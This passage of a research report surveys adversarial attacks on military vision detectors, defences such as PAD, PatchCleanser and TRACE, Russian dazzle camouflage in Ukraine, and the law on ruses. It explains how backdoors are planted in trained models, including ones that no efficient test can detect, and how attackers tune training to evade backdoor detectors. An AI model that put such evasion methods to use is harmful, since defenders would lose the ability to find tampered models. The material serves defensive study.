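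*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the radar image without adding anything to it. The attack shifts a grid of nine points laid over the image, and a thin plate spline, the formula that modelled wrinkles in the adversarial T-shirt, stretches the image smoothly between them. The centre point, on the vehicle, may move only slightly, while the eight outer points may move further. A gradient-based search adjusts the shifts until the classifier mislabels the image.

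Zhang and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 78.62% across eight classifiers when they had full access to each one, compared with 74.11% for the best earlier attack they tested. When they trained one classifier on attacked images to harden it, the success rate against it fell from 81.73% to 62.95%. They do not report a success rate for random warping, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the computed shifts.

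They chose to distort mainly the background because radar classifiers often depend on it. MSTAR encourages this dependence because, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, all its images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene. A model can therefore learn to recognise the ground around a T-72 instead of the tank. A system trained on vehicles in many places would be less likely to rely on the background, so warping it might have less effect.

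Of the two attacks, SAIPAS is the only one that people could build and test, by setting up metal reflectors at the computed positions and flying a radar past them. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack on this kind of radar. SRAW would require the ground to appear stretched. Zhang and colleagues call this challenging and suggest that deceptive jamming, which sends false echoes to the radar, might one day achieve it.

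### What public images cannot show about classified systems

Outsiders can't calculate how often any of these attacks would fool a detector in service, because they don't know its normal error rate, confidence threshold or training images. Tests on public substitutes can overstate or understate the risk. Buhrii's pasted vehicles were unusually easy to find. The vehicles in MilCivVeh are large in the frame and mostly filmed from the ground, whereas drone footage shows small vehicles from above. An army's detector could be more fragile than these models if it was trained on a few hundred secret images, or much harder to fool if it was trained on years of footage from several sensors.

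The likelihood of poisoning depends even more on facts that only the developer knows, such as whether a model started from a public data set, who drew the bounding boxes and who checked them. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers are beginning to use open data and ready-made models because working without them is very slow or even impossible. That makes poisoned data a plausible risk, but it doesn't show which systems contain any.

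The owner of a classified detector can answer some of these questions by repeating the experiments on it, but physical tests take more work. Liezenga and colleagues call for large military data sets that include real patches filmed in operational settings, and suggest starting with an existing collection of physical patches from another field.

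## Defences, what they stop and what they cost

The most direct defence against evasion is to attack the detector while it is still learning. In adversarial training, software computes an attack on each batch of training images and then trains the model to give the correct answers anyway. In the notation used for the gradient sign step, it looks for the parameters θ that

minimise E [ max over η of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

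where η ranges over the changes that the defender expects an attacker to make.

The linear model used to explain the gradient sign step can also show how adversarial training works. The attack moved a truck's score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4. Adversarial training computes the loss from the attacked score, so the model learns to drop weights that contribute little. If it halves the total weight and the truck still scores 0.6 before the attack, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.5, to 0.1, and the truck keeps its label. But some of the dropped weights carried weak but useful evidence, so accuracy on ordinary images tends to fall.

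Training also takes longer. If the software computes each attack in ten gradient steps, every training step takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *PAD* that the method doesn't suit models already in use, and that each new attack requires more retraining.

The protection is also limited to the kinds of change used in training. *IPG* (2025), which studies how to generate varied patches for training, identifies the many places where a patch can appear as a particular difficulty. The gain can be modest even against a known attack, as it was when researchers hardened a radar classifier against the SRAW warping attack. *PBCAT* (2025) uses the method against physical attacks on detectors, and *ARMOR* (2026) applies it to aerial detectors with little training data.

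### Finding a patch and removing it

A defender who can't retrain the detector can clean up the image first. PAD, the method of Jing and colleagues, looks for patches in two ways and needs no examples of attacks:

- It slides a window across the image and calculates how much each window's pixels reveal about those of its neighbours. Road next to road is fairly predictable, but a computed pattern has little to do with the coat around it.
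- It saves the image again at several JPEG quality settings and measures how much each area changes. A patch from another source often reacts differently from the rest of the picture.

PAD averages the two resulting maps and keeps the highest fifth of the values. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines every region in the image, and PAD blacks out each region that lies at least half inside the suspicious area. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv5s on pedestrian photographs.

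| Patch | Without PAD | With PAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.72 | 96.17 |
| Printable patch of Thys and colleagues | 28.47 | 84.01 |
| Natural-looking patch, best case for PAD | 38.30 | 78.97 |
| Natural-looking patch, worst case for PAD | 35.96 | 42.01 |

The scores on images without a patch show that PAD seldom removed anything important from them. On APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches, PAD cut the attack success rate to 2.27%.

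PAD did much worse in a later test on street footage. Cao and colleagues computed patches on YOLOv2 and measured their strict success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if no detection box touches the person. On the same kind of pedestrian photographs, PAD lowered the rate from 23.25% to 18.02%. On two sets of high-resolution driving images, the rate rose with PAD, from 38.37% to 50.68% and from 43.12% to 48.40%. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings behind the pedestrians instead. Removal also works poorly against adversarial camouflage, because blacking out the pattern on a fully painted truck would hide the truck from the detector.

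### Masking with a guarantee

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, designed a defence for image classifiers that is certified. On some images, they can prove that it gives the right label whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, as long as it isn't too large. It works in three steps:

1. Cover part of the image with a mask and classify the result. Repeat this with a set of masks so arranged that at least one of them covers the entire patch, wherever it is. If all the answers agree, output that label.
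2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If all these twice-masked images give the same minority label, output it.
3. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

To see why this works, suppose the classifier labels a clean picture "truck" under every possible pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch, which one of the masks, M, covers. Under M, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one under M, so the classifier labels it "truck", both with M alone and with any second mask added.

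Suppose the patch makes the classifier output "bus" under another mask, N. Adding M to N covers the patch and changes the output to "truck", so "bus" fails the test in step 2, as would any other wrong label. If "truck" is a minority label, it passes step 2 under M, and if it is the majority label, step 3 returns it. The masks can't all give the same wrong label, because M always gives "truck". An attacker who knows how the defence works still can't change the result.

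The guarantee requires extra computing time. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), masks placed s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width p. For this 32-pixel patch, masks placed 33 pixels apart must be 64 pixels wide, and a six-by-six grid of them is enough. The classifier then runs 36 times on a clean image instead of once, and 36 more times for every mask that gives a minority label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, likewise reports that larger patches require larger masks and that more masks require more checks.

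PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 83.9%, compared with about 55% for the best earlier certified defences. Against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues could certify 62.1% of the images. Checking whether an image qualifies requires its true label, so the figure is an estimate of how often the defence will hold in use, and an operator can't use it to tell which images are safe. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch, once the system is in service.

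A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that the system will raise an alarm when a patch causes an error. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to images that earlier methods couldn't certify, such as those whose masked copies get different labels. But an attacker can set off the alarm constantly, which may be enough to disable a system that has no person to take over.

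Neither certificate can cover a vehicle painted all over. A mask large enough to hide the whole pattern would hide the whole truck, and the classifier would no longer label the image "truck". Better masks wouldn't help, because the guarantee must hold for any pixels the attacker puts inside the patch. If the patch covers the entire truck, those pixels could reproduce the empty road behind it, and no classifier can label the same image both "truck" and "empty road". Real paint can't reproduce the road this way, so a guarantee for painted vehicles would have to be based on how paint can look under changing light and angles.

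Using several patches at once can also break a defence's assumptions. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, divides up the image and needs at least one part to contain no patch pixels. When Jing and colleagues put a natural-looking patch on nearly every visible person, YOLOv3's mAP was 64.93 without a defence and 29.28 with ObjectSeeker.

### What each backdoor check needs

Backdoor defences differ most in what they require the defender to have. Liezenga and colleagues distinguish defences that need the model from those that need only the data. They chose a data-only defence for AutoDetect because one tool can then serve many systems.

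| Defence | What the defender needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Training images and labels, usually some known to be clean | People inspect flagged images, or good data goes too |
| Neural Cleanse | The model's internals and some clean images | A separate search for each label |
| Detector Cleanse | The detector's outputs, clean image content, knowledge of the attacker's goal | Repeated runs for each object |
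| TRACE | The detector's outputs and public pictures | About 80 extra runs per image |
| Retraining on clean data | A model the owner can change, clean labelled images | Training time, and the backdoor may survive |

Filtering works best against repeated, visible patches with wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering and trigger reconstruction work less well when the trigger differs from image to image or when the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. It also describes models that behave normally until someone flips a single bit in the computer's memory. Inspecting the training images can't reveal this attack, and inspecting the model before delivery may miss it because the bit can be flipped later.

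Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that make the model give that label to every clean image:

minimise over m, Δ: Σᵢ ℓ( θ, (1 − m) × xᵢ + m × Δ, t ) + λ × |m|

The last term keeps the mask small. Suppose nine of ten labels need a mask of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12. The tenth label probably has a trigger, and the recovered pattern shows roughly what it looks like. In a detector, the trigger may also make objects vanish or turn one class into another. The 80 classes of COCO alone give 6,320 pairs of source and target classes to search. ODSCAN and Django adapt the idea to detectors, but they need the training data as well as the model's internals.

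Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse alongside *BadDet* to check incoming images while the detector is in use. It applies STRIP's blending test to each detected object, overlaying clean image content and measuring how uncertain the class prediction becomes. The defender has to know what kind of backdoor to expect, which is rarely realistic.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which drops that requirement and runs two tests. In one, it faintly blends the image with 30 backgrounds and records how each object's confidence score varies. A real car scores lower against a volcano than against a road, but a trigger that the detector has learned to classify as "person" scores about the same against every background.

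An object that the trigger has hidden gives no score to compare, so TRACE also pastes small stop signs at many positions in about 50 further copies. Detectors recognise stop signs almost anywhere. Near a hidden trigger, however, the sign's score drops sharply, and when the sign covers the trigger, the score recovers and the missing object may reappear. An image looks suspicious if scores vary little across backgrounds or a lot across positions. (Real stop signs would fail the background test, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class.)

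The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over seven backdoor attacks on COCO. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.554 |
| DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.533 |

TRACE leaves the detector unchanged, so its drawbacks on clean images are false alarms and added processing time. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false alarm rate would flag a clean frame about every three seconds. Checking every frame would also take about 2,400 detector runs per second, so TRACE is more practical for single photographs or frames that already look odd.

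Retraining on clean images is the simplest remedy, but in the *BadDet* tests it worked against some of the attacker's goals and not others.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to evade it. Somebody making a patch against a detector protected by PAD could optimise it to lower both the detector's score and the chance that PAD flags the patch. The patches in the *PAD* experiments described above are all older than PAD, so those results show only how it performs against attackers who don't know about it. This problem dates back to at least 2017, when a paper cited in *ARMOR* bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

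TRACE did badly in such an evaluation, although its designers describe the result as resistance. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add a loss term that trains the detector to respond similarly to clean and triggered images in both TRACE tests. A weight λ sets the strength of this term relative to the backdoor objective.

| Attacker's goal | Area under ROC curve, smallest λ | Attack success, smallest λ | Area under ROC curve, largest λ | Attack success, largest λ |
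|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | 0.942 | 97.5% | 0.620 | 73.3% |
| Hide an object | 0.851 | 89.3% | 0.594 | 58.3% |
| Change one object's class | 0.929 | 94.7% | 0.614 | 68.1% |

With the largest λ, TRACE was only slightly better than guessing. The attacks did lose much of their power, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but a backdoor that works in 58% to 73% of attempts and that TRACE can barely detect is still a serious threat. This attacker has to control the training process, since someone who only supplies poisoned images can't add a term to the loss.

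### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some settings, better tests can't detect a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. They proved two main results, which show that the company can hide a backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a small verifier to the model. The verifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as cryptography assumes, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original models differ. This works for any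 model, but someone who examines the model's internals might notice the verifier.

The other construction withstands even that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for simple networks with one hidden layer. Their main example computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then fits the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws them so that adding a secret key k to the input shifts every gᵢ · x by about half a cycle, plus some whole number of cycles. A half-cycle shift reverses the sign of a cosine. For example, cos 60° is 0.5 and cos 240° is −0.5. Adding k therefore reverses the sign of every term and of their sum, so the model gives the opposite label.

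According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from one without a backdoor, even with all its parameters and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

Unlike this network, a military truck detector has many layers and learns by gradient descent, and the theorem does not prove that a fully undetectable backdoor exists for such a model. The trigger is also a precise change to the input numbers, which a camera would probably spoil. Goldwasser and colleagues note, however, that error-correcting codes could make the signature version less fragile.

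Retraining may not help the client either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it, whatever the loss. A client would probably notice that retraining had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who trains the model with trusted code and random numbers, because the company's advantage comes entirely from choosing both itself. A client who must outsource training can supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone, and the proof doesn't help a client who relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure.

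Controlling the training doesn't remove poisoned data, though. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data alone can't meet their strict definition of undetectability. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers whose only influence is through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a similar recogniser. If the trigger is too complex for the model to learn this way, the attack fails. In supporting experiments on language models, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the recogniser either rose together or both stayed at chance.

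The defender's main difficulty is getting examples of the trigger. An army that has never seen the trigger has no labelled pictures of it, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide any. Tests with bandanas and tattoos showed that even a simple trigger can get past the usual filters.

A backdoor that nobody can find may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. For example, a program that adds numbers modulo 100 may fail on some inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program compute 7 + 40 = 47, then 5 − 40 = 65, then 47 + 65 = 12. The program never receives 7 + 5, so corrupting only that input has no effect. Repeating the process with many random numbers and taking the majority answer removes most other errors. The proofs for trained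 models require the true labels to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and nobody has shown that labels like "this image contains a truck" do.

### Sensors, tracking and people

Other parts of the system can catch a detector's mistakes, but how well they do so depends largely on how the designers connect them. Suppose a painted truck escapes the ordinary camera 80% of the time and a thermal camera 30% of the time, independently. If either sensor alone can raise an alert, the truck escapes both only 24% of the time, but the system produces false alarms from both sensors. If the software requires both sensors to agree, the detection rate is only 14%, lower than with the ordinary camera alone. Attackers can also target the second sensor, as the insulating clothing designed to defeat thermal cameras shows.

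Tracking over time helps when an adversarial pattern occasionally fails to hide a truck, because the software can carry a good detection through the frames that follow, but it can't help if the detector never finds the truck.

Running several different models helps because a pattern computed on one often fails on another. The VFACamou clothing computed on Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv3 only 40.32% of the time, so it could hide them from both detectors at most that often. Running a second detector roughly doubles the computation, and an attacker can also compute a pattern on several models at once. Against backdoors, the models must also have different origins, because two detectors built on the same poisoned data or the same tampered base model may respond to the same trigger.

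Rapid retraining can work well once the defender has examples, as it did in RAND's radar test. A conspicuous pattern, such as the stripes on trucks in Ukraine, may even give a retrained detector an extra feature to recognise. But retraining doesn't begin until somebody notices the missed vehicles, and each new batch of field images gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

Human reviewers can close this gap only if they also see frames in which the software found nothing. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about 2.6 million frames a day. If the system sends a random one in a thousand to a reviewer, each camera adds nearly 2,600 frames a day to the reviewer's work. A truck in view for ten seconds has about a 26% chance of appearing in at least one of those frames. That is too slow and unreliable to stop a particular truck. But if trucks with the same pattern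 keep passing, a reviewer will probably find one soon, and the frame can go into the next round of training.

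## Camouflage against machine vision in the war in Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with old tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone, an American defence news site, guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find targets by matching camera images to stored ones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick (2026) treats this as confirmation in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Moore's remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse such software, but she named no model and gave no error rate.

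Russia has also painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. A painted aircraft has to look real enough for the software to identify it as an aircraft, whereas the tyres are supposed to make a real aircraft harder to recognise.

### Stripes, orange paint and dummies

Photographs of striped Russian trucks began to circulate at the end of May 2026. According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian defence outlet Defense Express reported on one of them on 30 May. By 1 June Newdick had described two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both covered nearly the whole exterior, including the wheels and tyres, which computed patterns for cars usually leave bare.

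Russia has painted zebra stripes on trucks in Ukraine, but the photographs don't show how many trucks or why. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian report, describes the paint as a measure against the optics of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, cites a Russian military blogger who called it an attempt to confuse drone guidance. It also cites James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, who said that this was "almost certainly" the purpose. Neither report quotes a Russian official on the purpose of the stripes.

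The purpose of later measures is less certain. In August, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of occupied Mariupol, reported that Russian forces had started painting military trucks orange instead of blue. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* quotes him saying nobody knew whether they wanted to confuse drones or had run out of blue paint. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* suggests that orange trucks pass for road-maintenance vehicles. Such a disguise would slow down a human operator as well as the software, and it raises legal questions that stripes don't.

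Photographs taken at Kronstadt in August show two small anti-submarine ships of Russia's Baltic Fleet with hulls painted to look like the fronts of buildings. Volný's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) says that other ships in the fleet have zebra stripes and that nobody has verified the effect in combat.

In November 2026, Ukrainian monitoring channels published images of dummies in uniform beside roads in occupied territory. Some stood on pickup trucks with mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Focus.ua's *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* (2026) notes that the source of the images does not say what the dummies are for, and that analysts only suppose they are meant for drones that find targets by themselves. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says there is no reliable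 data on whether the dummies work. Ukraine also uses decoys, and the steel company Metinvest had supplied Ukraine's armed forces with 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*.

### What the Hornet does by itself

The striped trucks appeared while Ukraine was attacking supply roads far behind the front with "middle strike" drones, which can reach 200 kilometres or more. The Hornet, one of the main types, is made of polystyrene and reportedly costs $6,000. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, also reposted from France 24, describes video after video in which a red square marks a truck before the drone dives. A Russian blogger quoted there says the drones fly at an altitude of about 200 metres.

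Ukraine's defence ministry says that an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where the onboard computer takes over navigation and targeting. The ministry also says the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). It gives no error rates.

Ukrainian accounts differ slightly on how often a person makes the final decision to attack. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the Azov corps, which developed the long-range version of the Hornet, said that the AI can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. Under corps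 policy, the operator alone decides, but the officer also said that a person "usually" makes the final decision.

AI targeting was in wide use by September. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. A pattern that fools the software could therefore matter even if a person approves every strike.

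### Why stripes might work without a computer

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint pushes trucks "out of distribution". An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not somebody designed it to deceive. Training a detector on thousands of green trucks does not determine how it will score a zebra-striped one.

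A simple model might add 0.3 to a truck's score for green paint, 0.2 for dark tyres and 0.3 for a clear outline of cab and cargo bed, and report anything that scores above 0.5. A green truck with all three features scores 0.8. Stripes that remove the first two contributions and blur half the outline lower the score to 0.15, so the model misses the truck. The painter doesn't need to know these numbers. If a second model adds 0.6 for the outline and 0.1 each for paint and tyres, the same stripes lower its score to 0.3. But if the stripes hardly blur the outline, the second model still gives the truck about 0.6 and detects it.

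The search for adversarial camouflage uses such numbers, so it can add colours and shapes that count as evidence against a truck, as well as hide the features that count in favour. An article from The Economist, which Infobae published in Spanish in July 2026, compares the stripes with the 3D-printed turtle that software classified as a rifle. Both present software with something unexpected, but the turtle's texture came from this kind of search, and there is no public evidence that anyone computed the stripes.

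In the simulated tests of the DTA camouflage, a mosaic of random colours made one detector much worse at finding the car but affected another far less. The tests used civilian detectors and the mosaic was not striped, but the effect of stripes may depend just as much on the detector.

Military detectors may be especially sensitive to unusual paint because developers train them narrowly. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. A detector strict enough to make that distinction may also fail to recognize an army truck painted with stripes.

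Broad stripes also keep their shape at a distance better than fine patterns such as the printed patches on RAND's Jeep. From 200 metres, the typical drone camera assumed in the discussion of that test would show half-metre stripes about four pixels wide on a truck about 67 pixels long. (The Hornet's real camera may differ.)

### Heat, and what the operator sees

The most common objection to the paint is that thermal cameras can still detect the truck. Fast Company (2026) calls a painted truck "thermally identical to any other". This is probably too strong, since black paint gets warmer in the sun than white paint and a thermal camera may pick up some of the difference, but stripes don't hide a hot engine. Newdick says more cautiously that infrared sensors may not have trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the British defence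 institute RUSI, says in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that the result also depends on how drones combine visible-light and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

People can see a striped truck more easily than a green one. Defense Express argues that the paint will have little more than a slight psychological effect on a Ukrainian operator who already has the truck in view. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026) repeats this argument and reports doubts about the whole tactic on the grounds that people still choose the targets.

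However, a person can only approve a target after noticing it. RFE/RL describes a reported "choose-and-forget" mode in which the operator picks an object that the AI may have flagged, which could let one person oversee several drones. An operator with five video feeds can switch to the one where the software flags a green truck, but a striped truck that the software misses may drive out of view before the operator checks that feed. Newdick likewise presumes that the paint is meant for the search phase rather than the final dive. The paint would give little protection from an operator who watches a single feed throughout.

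### How long a pattern stays useful

Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly. It would be useful until Ukraine collected thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, retrained the AI on them and loaded the new model onto its drones. Russia could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. According to The Economist's article in Infobae, striped trucks will enter the training data once they are common enough. The paint therefore stays effective longest when few trucks have it, which limits how many it can protect.

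Collecting the images may not take long. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but they are nearly alike. The retrained detector would need footage from many angles and in different light. Developers can also generate training images on a computer. Newdick mentions this but finds it unclear how hard it would be to deal with an endless supply of new patterns. He also cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on computer vision and gain little once a new pattern appeared.

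Humphreys's cycle could continue if the detector learns from each round only that zebra stripes can mean a truck, because swirls may then defeat it again. The next pattern will be less useful if the detector learns to ignore paint and rely on shape. No public test shows which of these happens in Ukrainian drones.

Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling pattern may show this cycle already under way. That seems unlikely, because Newdick described both patterns on 1 June, days after the first photographs. Two units may have painted their trucks differently.

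The stripes could become a liability if drones were retrained to target them. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks. But Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana that a system trained too aggressively on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Such a mistake could kill people on roads that soldiers and civilians share.

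### No measured effect

No measurement of the stripes' effect is public as of November 2026. Lrytas reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but the paint had barely appeared by then, and the count doesn't separate vehicles by colour. The Azov officer told Altman in June that Russia had no effective way to protect its supplies, but he was also talking about nets and men with shotguns, and he has an obvious interest in making that claim. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes doubted that they would affect modern AI.

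Fast Company reports that AI using radar images identified camouflaged Russian warships at Novorossiysk with over 90% accuracy. Radar doesn't register paint as a camera does, so this figure doesn't show whether painted stripes fool a camera.

A useful test would compare how often the same software detects striped and green trucks under similar conditions. If it detected 800 of 1,000 green trucks and 60 of 100 striped ones, the detection rates would be 80% and 60%. Counting destroyed trucks isn't enough without knowing how many of each kind drove past. Ukraine probably has the video for such a comparison, but publishing the comparison would show Russia which patterns work.

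### The dazzle ships of 1917 and 1918

In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle camouflage, bold geometric shapes that made it hard to judge a ship's course, speed and distance through a periscope. A submarine had to aim ahead of a moving ship. For example, a torpedo travelling at 36 knots takes about 54 seconds to cover 1,000 metres, and a ship crossing at 12 knots moves about 333 metres in that time. A commander who judges the ship's speed to be 9 knots aims only 250 metres ahead and misses its centre by 83 metres, enough to miss a 100-metre ship altogether. Dazzle thus interfered with aiming at a ship that had already been found, whereas the stripes on Russian trucks are supposed to prevent recognition.

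Fast Company gives these figures from a British Admiralty analysis of 1918:

| | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

Submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships slightly more often than other ships, but a smaller share of their hits were amidships, and they sank a smaller share of the ships they hit. The lower share of hits amidships fits the idea that commanders aimed worse. If the same proportion of attacks had hit both kinds of ship, sinkings per sailing would have been nearly equal (1.47 × 0.43 = 0.63 for dazzle-painted ships and 1.12 × 0.54 = 0.60 for the others). However, Fast Company doesn't give the proportion of attacks that hit, which is what dazzle was meant to lower.

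American figures seem more favorable to camouflage paint. Between March and November 1918, 78 unpainted merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons were sunk, against 18 camouflaged ones. These totals can't show which group was safer without the number of ships in each. With 1,000 unpainted ships and 100 painted ones, the loss rates would be 7.8% and 18%, but with 500 of each they would be 15.6% and 3.6%. Even if the group sizes were known, the ships may have differed in size, speed, route or escort, any of which could have affected losses more than paint did.

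## Whether deceiving a targeting system is lawful

The law of armed conflict lets an army paint stripes on its trucks to confuse a drone's software, because camouflage is a permitted form of deception. Other ways of fooling the same software may be war crimes. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it.

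Customary law, which comes from what states do out of a sense of legal duty, also binds states that haven't joined the treaty. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, writes in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* that the treaty's rule on perfidy generally counts as customary, though the United States doesn't accept the ban on capturing an enemy by perfidy.

### What the rules require

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to tell military targets from civilians and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Articles 57 and 58 add duties of precaution. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in every military operation. When they attack, they must do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, to verify the target,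 and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. The defending side must protect the civilians it controls as far as feasible.

Some of these duties apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Printing a sticker isn't violent, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from NATO's cyber defence centre, reports wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. States disagree about operations that only stop something from working. France, Germany and Japan accept that these can be attacks, while Denmark and Israel consider only physical damage relevant.

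Article 37 separates permitted ruses from perfidy. Ruses mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule, and the article gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, intending to betray that belief. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* includes false surrender, faked wounds and pretended civilian status among its examples.

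Article 38 separately bans improper use of the red cross and similar emblems, even if nobody is harmed. Price gives the example of a unit that sends soldiers forward under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. This doesn't break the ban in Article 37, because it kills nobody, but it is still an illegal use of the flag.

### A hidden tank, false aid workers and armed villagers

A computed pattern that makes a detector miss a tank is camouflage and therefore a lawful ruse. The same is probably true of the Russian warships painted to look like the fronts of buildings. Price cites a distinction between blending into a man-made background, which is lawful, and posing as a civilian in a crowd, which can be perfidious.

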